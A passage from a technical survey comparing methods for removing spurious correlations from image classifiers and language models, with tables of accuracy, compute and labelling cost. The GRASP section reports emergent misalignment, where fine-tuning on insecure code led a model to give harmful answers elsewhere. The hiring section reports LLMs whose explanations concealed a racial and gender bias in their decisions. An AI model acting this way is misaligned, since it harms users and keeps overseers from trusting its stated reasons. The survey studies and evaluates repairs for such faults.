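Hakemi and colleagues list their method as needing no group labels in training or validation, where group labels are annotations of the original training data that combine class and spurious feature. They point out that a developer only has to know what the spurious feature is and have some data for teaching the copied network to recognise it. These data can come from outside the original training set, which helps someone who has the model but not that set.

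But their own experiments used a lot of labels. For CelebA they trained the copy's last layer with gender labels for all 202,599 portraits, including the validation and test images. Combined with the hair colours, those labels give a group label for every picture. For Waterbirds they used 16,788 images, with labelled water and land scenes from another collection and masks that mark the outline of each bird.

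The neutralisation rate is a bigger problem for the claim. Hakemi and colleagues find it by binary search. They count a rate as too high if the average falls a lot compared with the worst group's gain, or if a different group becomes the worst. A developer can only check this by measuring each group separately, which requires group labels on some evaluation set.

In practice, the edit therefore has roughly the same requirements as DFR. DFR also repairs a finished network, although Hakemi and colleagues call their method the only post-hoc one in the comparison. The edit's main advantages are that its data need not show the original classes, and that a developer can set the rate to keep some reliance on a feature that is useful in moderation, such as the sea behind a seagull.

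### Removing a direction from the embeddings

The background usually affects many embedding values at once. Instead of changing the weight on one of them, a developer can look for a direction, a particular combination of values, that represents the background, and remove it from every embedding. If $u$ is a vector of length one in that direction, the edit is

$$e' = e - (u\cdot e)\,u$$

This is a linear projection. It leaves everything at right angles to $u$ unchanged.

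A single projection may not be enough, because other directions can carry the same information. Iterative null-space projection (Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) trains a linear classifier to predict the spurious feature, projects out the direction the classifier used, and repeats this on what is left until a new classifier does no better than guessing. LEACE (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) reaches the same goal with one formula. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) explains that LEACE relies on the principle that perfect linear erasure is possible if the average embedding is made the same for every value of the feature.

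Equal averages are enough because the logistic loss $\ell$ is convex. For any linear classifier with weights $w$ and constant $b$, and for each value $z$ of the spurious feature,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(w\cdot e + b)\mid z\big] \;\ge\; \ell(w\cdot\mu + b)$$

where $\mu$ is the average embedding that all values of $z$ share. The right-hand side is the loss of a classifier that gives every image the same score. No linear classifier can therefore achieve a lower loss than one that ignores the embedding altogether.

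This guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Suppose an embedding value is 0 for every land background and −1 or +1, equally often, for water. Both averages are 0, so logistic regression learns nothing about the background from this value, but a later layer that can square it can identify the background perfectly. Projection is therefore safest just before the last layer, where only a linear step remains.

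The core feature may also be lost if the data is biased. In the earlier example, the bird value $c$ and the background value $s$ are each +1 or −1, and the faulty last layer has weights 1 and 1.5. Suppose both kinds of bird are equally common and the background matches the bird in 95% of images. The average of $c$ is then 0.9 for water backgrounds and −0.9 for land, so the difference between the averages for the two backgrounds points along $(0.9, 1)$, almost as much along the bird value as along the background value. Once this direction is projected out, the faulty last layer gives a score of $-0.19\,(c - 0.9s)$, which has the wrong sign for all four groups.

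On balanced data the average of $c$ is the same for both backgrounds, so the difference points along $s$ alone. Removing it leaves a score of $c$, which is always right. A developer who wants to remove a direction should therefore estimate it from data in which the spurious feature and the label are unrelated, or refit the last layer afterwards.

### Deleting named concepts

Some models don't require a search for a direction, because their internal values already represent named concepts. A concept bottleneck model scores each image for a list of concepts, such as "bill" or "lake", and then predicts the class from these scores. Many recent versions get the scores from CLIP, a network trained on images with captions, by comparing the image's embedding with the embedding of each concept's name.

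Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026), in *CHOQOLATE*, built such a model so that a developer can cut out a concept after training. Their model combines the concept scores $u_1, \dots, u_p$ into eight intermediate values, or nodes, each of the form

$$\mathcal{C}(u) = \sum_j a_j u_j + \sum_{j<l}\big(b_{jl}\min(u_j,u_l) + c_{jl}\max(u_j,u_l)\big)$$

The weights are never negative and add up to one. The minimum is high only if both concepts are present, and the maximum is high if either is. A second layer of the same kind turns the nodes into class scores.

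To remove a concept, the developer sets every first-layer weight that involves it to zero and rescales the rest, with no further training. Suppose a node's weights are 0.4 for "bill", 0.1 for "feet", 0.3 for "lake" and 0.2 for the minimum of "bill" and "lake". Removing "lake" sets the last two to zero, and rescaling raises "bill" to 0.8 and "feet" to 0.2.

Kazmierczak and colleagues compared this with a model trained without the spurious concepts from the start. Waterbirds had 57 concepts, 9 of them spurious, and CelebA had 47, 12 of them spurious. Each cell gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy.

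| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 84.6% / 46.5% | 89.2% / 23.9% |
| Trained without the spurious concepts | 88.4% / 60.3% | 91.8% / 32.2% |
| Spurious concepts zeroed afterwards | 89.5% / 68.3% | 92.4% / 37.8% |
| Linear projection | 88.5% / 58.8% | 91.7% / 32.0% |
| Calibrated linear projection | 88.6% / 64.1% | 89.4% / 11.4% |
| DFR | 85.7% / 53.2% | 87.0% / 37.9% |
| Group DRO | 82.1% / 67.3% | 85.5% / 47.2% |

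Zeroing the concepts afterwards did at least as well as never using them. Its higher figures don't prove that it is better, because its worst-group results have margins of error of 10 points on Waterbirds and 12 on CelebA. Kazmierczak and colleagues call the two methods comparable.

The two projection methods remove directions that CLIP associates with descriptions of the spurious feature, so they need no labelled images. Both helped on Waterbirds, but on CelebA the calibrated version halved the worst group's accuracy, so a direction found from text can be the wrong one for the images.

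Every worst-group accuracy for CelebA in the table is below 50%, while DFR reaches 88% on an ordinary ResNet-50. A bottleneck of about 50 concepts and eight nodes evidently loses much of what the task needs. On Waterbirds, even the model that never had the spurious concepts misclassified two-fifths of its worst group. CLIP's entangled scores may be part of the reason. Kazmierczak and colleagues cite evidence that CLIP gives high scores to concepts that are absent but suggested by the scene, so a score for "webbed feet" might rise whenever there is water in the picture, even after "lake" is deleted.

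They say the method needs no annotation, but they knew the spurious concepts in advance from how the benchmarks were made. Someone with a new model would have to pick the spurious ones out of the list. The edit also works only on a model of this design, so it can't repair an ordinary image network already in use.

### Deleting features from a language model

The internal values of a language model have no names, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break each internal vector $x$ into a sum of simpler features:

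$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

Each $v_i$ is a fixed direction, and $f_i(x)$ measures how active that feature is. Only a few features are active at a time, which makes it easier to see what each one responds to. The error $\epsilon(x)$ is whatever the features don't capture.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used these features to repair a classifier whose training data contained no counterexamples at all. They took biographies from the Bias in Bios data set and trained a linear classifier on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The repair, called SHIFT, has four steps:

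1. Estimate how much the classifier's output would change if each feature were set to zero, using gradients so that each feature doesn't need a separate run.
2. Collect the features with the largest effects. In this case there were 67.
3. Have a person look at the text that activates each feature most and the words that it promotes, and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
4. Set the irrelevant features to zero and, optionally, train the classifier further on the original data.

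The researchers judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant, including some that promoted words associated with women. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The middle column shows how often its answer matched the person's gender, where 50% means it did not rely on gender.

| Classifier | Profession correct | Answer matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
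| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features deleted by hand | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Same, then trained further | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Group DRO and DFR could not have worked here, because the training data had no male nurses or female professors to give weight to. Instead, a person who knew that gender shouldn't matter supplied the missing information. Choosing features by hand worked better on the worst group than choosing them by their measured effect on gender predictions, even though that measurement used labelled, balanced data. Neurons were much less useful, and Marks and colleagues gave up on judging them by hand because they could interpret hardly any.

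The further training in step 4 raised worst-group accuracy by 13 points, even though it used the same biased biographies. In the fine-tuning experiments, more training on data without counterexamples left the shortcut in place. Further training helped here because the features that carried gender stayed switched off, so the classifier learned to use the other features better.

SHIFT depends on the quality of the autoencoders. In this experiment, the error term accounted for 1% to 15% of the variation in the internal vectors, and nobody can inspect what it contains. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the experiment with autoencoders specialised for rare concepts. Before further training, accuracy (apparently for the worst group) was 88.5% with the specialised autoencoders and 76.0% with the general-purpose ones. After further training, it was 89.5% and 89.0%. Better features can therefore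 replace most of the retraining.

Training the autoencoders takes a lot of computation, though only once per model. The person inspecting the features also has to recognise the spurious ones, which is easier for gendered words than for an unfamiliar quirk of the data. The results come from a single-task classifier built on a model with only 70 million weights, so they don't measure how much general ability a large chatbot would lose if someone deleted dozens of its features.

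### Editing out race and gender in hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks measured that loss on models of 12 to 27 billion weights. They asked language models whether to interview a job applicant, using pairs of résumés that differed only in signs of race or gender, such as the name. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the four open models they tested showed a gap of less than 2 percentage points between groups. The gap grew when they added a real company's name, location and description of its culture. For Mistral Small 24B, it rose from 2 to 11 points, in favour of Black applicants. Wherever a bias appeared, it favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men.

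Where models explained their decisions, the explanations never mentioned race or gender, so reading them would not have exposed the fault.

The repair, affine concept editing, shifts the model's internal vectors to a neutral point between two groups. At each layer it works as follows:

1. Average the internal vectors over inputs that signal one group, and separately over inputs that signal the other.
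2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each entry by its standard deviation, and rescale the result to a vector $u$ of length one.
3. Measure how far each group's average lies along $u$, and take the midpoint $m$.
4. Whenever the model runs, move every internal vector $v$ to that midpoint:

$$v' = v - (v\cdot u - m)\,u$$

If the two groups average 5 and 3 along $u$, every vector's component along $u$ becomes 4. Plain projection would set it to 0, a value the later layers may never have received in training. This probably explains why setting the component to 0 worked for two of the model families but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

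Karvonen and Marks took the directions from short, artificial scenarios and tested them on real résumés. The remaining gap was typically under 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership of the alumni network of one of two historically Black colleges or two mostly white ones, a clue that removing names from résumés would have left in place. An earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan (2025) to erase race from two smaller models only halved the bias and did not carry over well to new prompts.

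To measure the loss of general ability, Karvonen and Marks used MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in many subjects.

| Model | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

The loss ranges from almost nothing to 3.7 points, so a developer has to measure it for each model. In settings without bias, the share of applicants the models accepted changed by at most 1.8 points.

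These results can't be compared with worst-group accuracies because nobody knows which applicants deserved an interview. The experiment shows that the edited models treat matched résumés alike, but it doesn't measure whether they choose the right applicants. It also covered only two races and two genders.

### Blocking a direction during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a language model for a new task sometimes introduces the fault. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) explains this as a spurious correlation. It argues that the code examples were all written as if by someone hiding malicious intent, so the model learned the malicious character along with the code.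 The paper cites an earlier experiment in which the same kind of code did not cause the problem when it was presented as teaching material.

Casademunt and colleagues (2025) address such faults by removing an unwanted concept's direction from the model's internal vectors during fine-tuning. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues object that someone must first identify the concept, and that the method deletes it completely, although the original model may need it for legitimate purposes. For example, a model that helps with computer security presumably has to represent malicious intent.

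Their own method, GRASP, leaves the existing concept alone and only stops fine-tuning from adding to it:

1. Fine-tune a low-rank adapter in the usual way, and record the change $\Delta W$ that it makes to each weight matrix.
2. Find the single pattern that accounts for the largest part of this change. It consists of an input direction $v$ and an output direction $u$, the top singular vectors of $\Delta W$.
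3. Discard the adapter and start the fine-tuning again, removing this pattern from every gradient $g$:

$$g \leftarrow g - \langle g,\, uv^{\top}\rangle\, uv^{\top}$$

Step 2 needs no labels, but it assumes that the strongest pattern is the spurious one. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that this is approximately true if the spurious feature pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, while the task pushes them in many different directions. If the task's average gradient is a fifth as strong as the spurious feature's and is spread evenly over 16 directions, the pattern found matches the true spurious one with a score of at least 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, apart from sampling noise. If the task produces the strongest pattern, the method would block what the developer wants the model to learn. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues advise inspecting the pattern before removing it.

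In a coding model with 32 billion weights, GRASP removed all the measured misalignment and kept 98% of the performance that ordinary fine-tuning reached on the coding task. In a smaller model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, it cut misaligned answers to about a fifth. Fine-tuning a model on financial advice from right-leaning Reddit posts shifted its answers on unrelated political topics to the right. GRASP reduced that shift by more than half, and the financial advice got better.

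GRASP is closer to repeating the task training than to editing a finished model. It takes two fine-tuning runs and requires the fine-tuning data and the weights from before the fault appeared. Because it is designed to preserve whatever the original model contained, it can't remove a bias that was there before fine-tuning.

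## How do the remedies compare in cost and accuracy?

These accuracies come from papers with different starting models, data and ways of choosing settings, so a remedy's lead of a few points in one paper may not hold in another. Two papers compared several remedies under more similar conditions. In most of their tests where group labels were available, last-layer retraining did about as well as full retraining, and it takes far less computing. Pruning did best without group labels. Full retraining did far better than the other remedies in a different experiment, which tried to make a network recognise objects by shape instead of texture.

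### Repairing the same biased model

Le and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on each of three data sets and repaired each one in several ways, including their own pruning method, PruSC. They write that every repair started from the same biased model. For Group DRO, which isn't a repair, they trained a new model. Each cell below gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Group labels for fitting | CelebA | ISIC | Waterbirds |
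|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 90.1% / 49.7% | 86.9% / 34.4% | 91.5% / 74.9% |
| Group DRO | All training data | 93.0% / 88.7% | 87.7% / 59.0% | 90.3% / 87.0% |
| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | Reweighting set | 91.3% / 88.3% | 87.4% / 77.7% | 93.7% / 91.5% |
| Last-layer retraining on PruSC's data | None | 84.9% / 67.7% | 74.1% / 48.8% | 91.0% / 75.5% |
| Contrastive weight pruning | None | 88.9% / 73.2% | 86.4% / 45.1% | 82.2% / 66.4% |
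| PruSC | None | 91.0% / 89.7% | 86.1% / 75.1% | 89.4% / 82.5% |

On CelebA, the three best methods are within 1.4 points of each other. The CelebA figures for DFR match those that Kirichenko and colleagues published, down to the error margins, so Le and colleagues may have copied them instead of repairing their own model. That would explain why DFR seems to raise average accuracy here, although it lowered the average by four points in the original tests.

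For ISIC, Le and colleagues gave DFR and Group DRO artificial examples of the missing group, malignant lesions with a coloured patch. They made the test images for this group in the same way, which should have helped both methods. Group DRO reached only 59.0%, while PruSC, which was given no such examples, reached 75.1%. Group DRO may have memorised the artificial images, as it can with any small group when regularisation is weak, but the cause is unclear. PruSC and DFR differed by 2.6 points, about as much as results varied between runs.

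On Waterbirds, PruSC's worst-group accuracy is nine points below DFR's. With contrastive weight pruning, the older pruning method, worst-group accuracy is 8.5 points lower than in the unrepaired model. Much of DFR's lead probably comes from the balanced backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation set. Last-layer retraining with balanced classes reached 92.6% when LaBonte and colleagues used that validation set, but only 75.5% when Le and colleagues used examples from the biased training set.

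The fairest comparison for PruSC is with last-layer retraining on the same data, with neither method using group labels. PruSC leads by 22 points on CelebA, 26 on ISIC and 7 on Waterbirds. The CelebA lead may be overstated, since the same last-layer repair reached 79.5% with a smaller network. Both methods also reuse images that the network has already fitted, which particularly handicaps last-layer retraining because it can't change the embeddings.

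The best CelebA result that Le and colleagues list from other papers is a worst-group accuracy of 90.3%, from SPARE, a 2024 method that trains the whole network. SPARE clusters the network's outputs early in training and then samples examples from small clusters more often. On Waterbirds its worst-group accuracy was 91.6%, level with DFR, and its average accuracy was 96.2%, 2.5 points higher than DFR's. SPARE needs group labels only for validation, so retraining the whole network can still be competitive for someone who has the original data.

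### A second comparison, with two spurious features

Deng and colleagues ran four of the methods in a single codebase. Besides Waterbirds and CelebA, they used two data sets in which the model has to ignore two features at once. In UrbanCars, the background and a nearby object both correlate with whether a car is an urban or a country car. The other is a version of CelebA in which the model has to detect a smile and ignore gender and age. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

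| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA smiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 49.1% | 79.0% | 56.7% | 40.3% |
| Just Train Twice | 80.2% | 80.8% | 56.7% | 62.7% |
| DFR | 81.3% | 91.3% | 78.1% | 73.9% |
| Group DRO | 88.0% | 88.8% | 74.1% | 55.7% |

Deng and colleagues found group DRO nearly seven points ahead of DFR on CelebA, where other papers found the two about level. Deng's team may have used a weaker version of DFR. The 80.7% they give as DFR's published result for this network is the figure Kirichenko and colleagues got by refitting the last layer on images from the training set instead of new ones.

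DFR leads on both data sets with two spurious features, by 18 points on the smiles data set. But in both tests, Deng and colleagues chose the saved version of each model by average accuracy. Idrissi and colleagues found that selecting this way lowered Group DRO's worst-group accuracy by about 15 points, so the selection method may account for much of DFR's lead.

On UrbanCars data with the usual correlations, average accuracy also fell from 97.5% with standard training to 86.8% with DFR. For Group DRO, the paper lists 74.1% as both the average and the worst-group accuracy, which is probably a copying error.

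### Where retraining is far ahead

Networks trained on ImageNet tend to recognise objects by texture, while people mostly go by shape. Geirhos and colleagues measured this in 2018 with images whose shape and texture conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Shape bias is the share of a model's decisions that follow the shape. To raise shape bias, Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized ImageNet, in which an algorithm repaints each picture in a different style so that its texture no longer indicates the class.

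Kirichenko and colleagues compared ResNet-50 networks trained on these images to an ordinary ImageNet network in which only the last layer was new. The final column shows accuracy on ImageNet-C, a set of blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted pictures.

| Training | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 21.4% | 76.0% | 39.8% |
| Whole network, stylised images only | 81.4% | 60.3% | 38.1% |
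| Last layer, stylised images only | 34.0% | 65.1% | 36.7% |
| Whole network, both kinds of image | 34.7% | 74.6% | 45.7% |
| Last layer, both kinds of image | 30.6% | 74.5% | 40.7% |

Retraining the whole model on stylised images alone raises shape bias by 60 points, while training only a new last layer on them raises it by less than 13. Neither model would be a good replacement for the original, because full retraining lowers ordinary ImageNet accuracy by 15.7 points and the new last layer lowers it by 10.9.

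With both kinds of image, the two approaches are much closer in shape bias and almost equal in ImageNet accuracy. The retrained network is still five points better on corrupted images, which suggests it learned features that a new last layer couldn't get from the old network.

Retraining also means more here than on the usual benchmarks, because it repeats the ImageNet training itself, the stage that produced the fault.

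### Compute

Training on an image takes about three times as much computing as classifying it. Both start with a forward pass, in which the network computes its prediction. In training, a backward pass then calculates how the loss depends on each layer's output and on each weight, and each of these two calculations takes about as much computing as the forward pass.

This gives a rough estimate for Waterbirds. Le and colleagues trained for 50 epochs, and the training set has 4,795 images. DFR needs one forward pass over the 1,199 validation images, after which it works with saved embeddings. The ratio is

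$$\frac{50 \times 4{,}795 \times 3}{1{,}199} \approx 600$$

This ratio is calculated rather than measured, and it leaves out the logistic regression, which is quick because it handles only 2,048 numbers per image. The ratio also depends on the number of epochs. It would be 3,600 with the 300 epochs that Sagawa and colleagues used for their longest runs, and 12 with the single epoch that gave Group DRO a worst-group accuracy of 86.0%. Training for 50 epochs on the balanced subsample of 224 images would take only 28 times as much computing as DFR.

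Fitting a new last layer saves less compute in the ImageNet experiment because it used a full-sized data set. Deng and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs. If each training step counts as three forward passes, that took about 270 times as much compute as calculating the embeddings once.

Mask training saves less computation than you might expect from its small number of adjustable values. PruSC freezes the weights, but it still has to backpropagate through the network to find how each keep-score affects the loss. It calculates the gradient for each masked weight, then multiplies it by the frozen weight and the slope of the mask function. A step therefore takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, and the contrastive loss adds more because each anchor has to be compared with positives and negatives. Fine-tuning an early layer while freezing the later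 ones also saves less than you might expect, because the gradient has to pass through all the later layers. Fine-tuning only the later layers takes less computation.

PruSC saves computation by using only about 10% of the training data and running the final fine-tuning for only a few epochs. If mask training took 50 epochs, the whole repair would take roughly 12% as much computation as the original training, not counting the extra computation for the contrastive loss.

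BISE, the pruning method of De Moura Matos and colleagues, scores whole filters, so it can skip the gradients for single weights. Each step then takes about as much compute as two forward passes instead of three. But BISE uses the whole training set and runs for 100 epochs, compared with 50 for the original CelebA model, because its temperature starts at 1, halves every ten epochs and has to fall below 0.001. It also trains its second classifier for 50 epochs at the start and another 50 after each halving. In total, BISE takes about 1.4 times as much compute as the original training if the developer saves the embeddings for each round of classifier training, and five times as much if the network recomputes them every epoch.

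A shorter repair schedule might be enough. On coloured digits, De Moura Matos and colleagues tried halving the temperature every epoch and, in a separate test, training the second classifier for one epoch at a time instead of 50. Each change lowered accuracy from 96.1% to 95.9%. With both changes, the repair would take about a fifth as much training as the original CelebA model, but they didn't test the two together.

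The smaller model can also eventually save as much computation as it took to find. BISE reduced the calculations for each CelebA image by 55%. On the original schedule with saved embeddings, the savings would equal the computation used for mask training after about 60 million predictions. That could be worthwhile for a busy online service, but a hospital would probably never make that many predictions.

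Researchers often say that a repair takes little compute without timing it. Le and colleagues argue that extracting a subnetwork takes less compute than retraining, but they present this as a motivation for the method, not as a measured result. De Moura Matos and colleagues contrast BISE with "expensive retraining", but their efficiency figures are for using the finished subnetwork, and their own schedule implies that finding it can take more compute than training the original model. Kirichenko and colleagues do report a rough time. After computing the embeddings, they fitted a last layer on the 1.2 million stylised images in minutes on one GPU. By comparison, a single epoch of Group DRO took a median of 39 minutes in Idrissi and colleagues' tests.

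### Tuning runs

Tuning Group DRO requires training the network again for each new setting. Sagawa and colleagues trained eight models, which at 50 epochs each on Waterbirds would take about 4,800 times as much computation as DFR. Tuning DFR adds almost no computation, because all seven penalty strengths use the same saved embeddings.

Pruning falls between fine-tuning and retraining in the work needed to tune it, because each new sparsity penalty or number of clusters requires a new mask but not a new network. Le and colleagues say PruSC needs no group labels, even for tuning, but a developer without any would have trouble noticing that they had removed too many or too few weights.

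Single-weight editing also needs only one round of forward passes, even when the developer tries many neutralisation rates. For the 16,788 images that Hakemi and colleagues used on Waterbirds, this takes about 2% of the computation of the original training.

### Labels and access to data

For models this small, labelling can easily cost more than computing. The estimates below assume that class labels already exist and that a person needs five seconds to record the spurious feature in an image.

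| Task | Images to check | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, training and validation sets | 5,994 | 8 hours |
| Waterbirds, validation set only | 1,199 | 1.7 hours |
| CelebA, training and validation sets | 182,637 | 254 hours |
| CelebA, validation set only | 19,867 | 28 hours |
| CelebA, blond people in the validation set | 3,056 | 4 hours |

Group DRO and BISE need the first kind of labelling in each data set, although BISE can use a briefly trained model's guesses instead. DFR needs only the validation labels. On CelebA, DFR can work with only the last row and a few hundred non-blond people, which cuts the labelling time from more than six weeks to less than a day.

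The time needed to label a spurious feature varies greatly. A program can find the negation words in MultiNLI without human help, but the spurious feature in the tumour study was microsatellite instability, which requires a laboratory test for each patient. When labelling is this slow, needing fewer labelled examples matters much more than saving GPU time. It may also be worth accepting a few wrong labels. On coloured digits, De Moura Matos and colleagues changed a random share of the spurious-feature labels, and BISE still improved on the original model at every noise level they tried, though sometimes only slightly.

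A developer may also lack the data a method needs. Group DRO, Just Train Twice, PruSC and BISE all use the original training set. A hospital that bought its model probably can't get that set, but it can collect a few hundred of its own images for DFR.

### Checking the model again

Changing the weights can affect people other than those the repair was meant to help, so even a repair that takes little compute requires a full set of tests. Le and colleagues repaired a CelebA model for gender, then measured its accuracy on the rarest combination of hair colour and each of several other attributes. DFR raised this accuracy from 42.3% to 78.0% for beards, which are closely linked to gender, but lowered it from 87.1% to 81.8% for pale skin and from 88.2% to 86.0% for age.

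PruSC improved accuracy on the rarest combination for every attribute, but not in every group. When Le and colleagues divided people by hair colour and age, the lowest accuracy among the four groups fell from 88.2% to 82.0% with PruSC and to 85.7% with Group DRO. They write that both methods raised worst-group accuracy for all the attributes, but their figures for age contradict this.

When several systems share one network, a developer has less to test after last-layer retraining. The embeddings stay the same, so the other systems' predictions don't change. Fine-tuning, pruning or retraining the shared network can change every system's predictions.

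Later updates can also undo a repair. Deng and colleagues continued standard training of their finished CelebA models on the original biased data for 30 epochs. The table shows worst-group accuracy for the smaller ResNet-18 network.

| Starting model | Before | After 30 more epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 43.9% | 40.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 81.1% | 42.8% |
| DFR | 80.6% | 43.7% |
| Group DRO | 86.3% | 42.6% |

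Full retraining gave no more protection than a new last layer. Deng and colleagues also tried adding a training penalty that pulls together the average embeddings of groups in the same class. With DFR, this left 63.5% after the extra epochs, but results varied widely between runs (standard deviation 12.7 points). With Group DRO, it left only 44.4%.

Something similar happened in the texture experiments. The network trained on both ordinary and stylised images had a shape bias of 34.7%. After Geirhos and colleagues fine-tuned it on ordinary ImageNet, its shape bias fell to 20.5%, slightly below that of the original network. A developer who regularly updates a model on biased data should therefore expect to repeat the repair and the tests after each update, so it matters more that last-layer retraining takes little compute.

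### The remedies side by side

The table below gives compute as a multiple of one run of the original task training. These figures are estimates based on the training lengths above, assuming 50 epochs for the balanced subsample and fine-tuning. The accuracies come from the experiments already described, which had different baselines, so small differences between rows mean little. The accuracies for Group DRO and PruSC are Le and colleagues' measurements.

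| Remedy | Data and labels | Compute | Worst group on CelebA, before and after | Losses and limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Original data, group labels throughout | 1 per run, 8 with tuning | 49.7% → 88.7% | Average 1.4 to 3.5 points lower in the original tests |
| Balanced subsample | Original data, group labels throughout | 0.03 to 0.05 per run | 79.7% → 85.6% | 9 points behind Group DRO on MultiNLI |
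| Just Train Twice | Original data, group labels for validation | More than 1 per run, with many runs to tune | 47.2% → 81.1% | Average 7.6 points lower |
| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | New examples with group labels | 0.001 to 0.002 | 46.9% → 88.3% | Average 4 points lower; can't add missing features |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | Small balanced set with group labels | About 0.1 on Waterbirds | 27.8% → 82.2% (probably worst-group) | Can memorise a small set |
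| PruSC | Original data, class labels | About 0.1, if mask training takes 50 epochs | 49.7% → 89.7% | 9 points behind DFR on Waterbirds |
| BISE | Original data, a spurious-feature label for every example | 1.4 to 5, perhaps 0.2 with a shorter schedule | 76.5% → 89.7% (average on balanced data) | Little gain when minority examples are very rare |
| Single-weight edit | Examples labelled for the spurious feature, group labels to set the rate | 0.01 to 0.02 | 48.8% → 84.9% | Fails if the two features are too entangled |
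| Deleting autoencoder features | Trained autoencoders and a person to judge the features | Low once the autoencoders exist | Not tested; 24.4% → 76.0% on biographies | Depends on recognising the spurious features |

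## How can one tell whether a repair has worked?

Researchers usually judge a repair by its worst-group accuracy. A clear rise means the model makes fewer mistakes in the groups they measured. But the model may still use the spurious feature, or it may have become worse on examples that nobody put in a separate group. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that the usual evaluation mainly confirms that a model avoids the shortcuts researchers already know about, and that removing those shortcuts can lead the model to rely on others.

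### How precise is worst-group accuracy?

Minority groups are often small in the test data too. If a model classifies a share $A$ of a group's $n$ test images correctly, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}}$$

The table applies this to a measured accuracy of 90%. The formula is only a rough guide for the group of 14.

| Group | Images | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
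| Waterbirds on land, if the validation set were as skewed as the training set | 14 | 16 points |
| Blond people with beards, in the CelebA test set used for PruSC | 64 | 7 points |
| Waterbirds on land, actual validation set | 133 | 5 points |
| Waterbirds on land, test set | 642 | 2 points |

In their detailed results, Le and colleagues report that PruSC, their pruning method, correctly classified 92.2% of the blond people with beards (59 images), compared with 85.9% (55 images) for Group DRO. Because both models were tested on the same images, the fairest comparison uses only the images on which they disagree. Even if PruSC was right on all of these, there would be only four, and chance alone would produce such a one-sided result one time in eight.

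The error margins reported in papers usually don't cover this uncertainty. Le and colleagues give a standard deviation of 0.7 points for Group DRO on this group, but that measures how much the result changes when they train the model again, and every run uses the same 64 images.

Taking the minimum over groups also pushes the measured score below the true one. If a model's true accuracy is 90% in each of four groups, and each group has 133 test images, the lowest of the four measured accuracies will average about 87%. With 16 such groups, it will average about 85%. A developer can avoid this error by finding the worst group on one half of the test data and measuring its accuracy on the other half. For a margin of error of 3 points at 90% accuracy, the second half needs nearly 400 examples from that group.

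### What the validation data give away

A method can also perform better in published tests than in practice because researchers tuned it with information that most developers lack. Le and colleagues point out that SELF, the selective last-layer method, is listed as annotation-free in its results tables, even though the researchers say in the same paper's limitations section that they used group-labelled data to choose models. Kumar makes a similar criticism of methods that guess the groups from a half-trained model, since researchers usually use group-labelled validation data to pick the stopping epoch.

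Comparison tables can spread the mistake. Li and colleagues' *Let Samples Speak* lists Just Train Twice as using no group labels in training or validation, and reports its worst-group accuracy as 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA. Those figures come from tuning with group labels. As noted earlier, the method did much worse when tuned without them.

Another problem with Waterbirds is that its validation set is already free of the correlation. It contains 133 waterbirds on each background, 466 landbirds on water and 467 on land. Le and colleagues note that nobody could build such a set without knowing the backgrounds, so a method that learns from it benefits from group labels even if it never uses them directly.

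Li and colleagues' own method, for example, learns a correction to the embeddings from the validation set, without group labels. It reached 91.1% on Waterbirds, 1.8 points below DFR. On CelebA, where the validation set is as skewed as the training set, it was 4 points below DFR.

Even tuning by plain average accuracy benefits from this validation set, because the two minority groups make up half of it, compared with 5% of the training set. If a model loses 10 points on each of these groups, its average falls by 5 points instead of half a point. Researchers could make the test more realistic by drawing a validation set with the same proportions as the training data, although it would contain only about 14 waterbirds on land.

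### A skin-lesion model that still responds to patches

In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023), Le, Schlötterer and Seifert examined the internals of a model after DFR had raised its worst-group accuracy. They trained a pretrained ResNet-50 on images of 14,445 benign skin lesions, 46% of them with a coloured patch beside the lesion, and 1,914 malignant ones without patches. To create the missing group, they pasted patches onto 60 malignant validation images and 479 malignant test images. They then refitted the last layer on balanced validation images. The table gives averages over five runs.

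| Group | Before DFR | After DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
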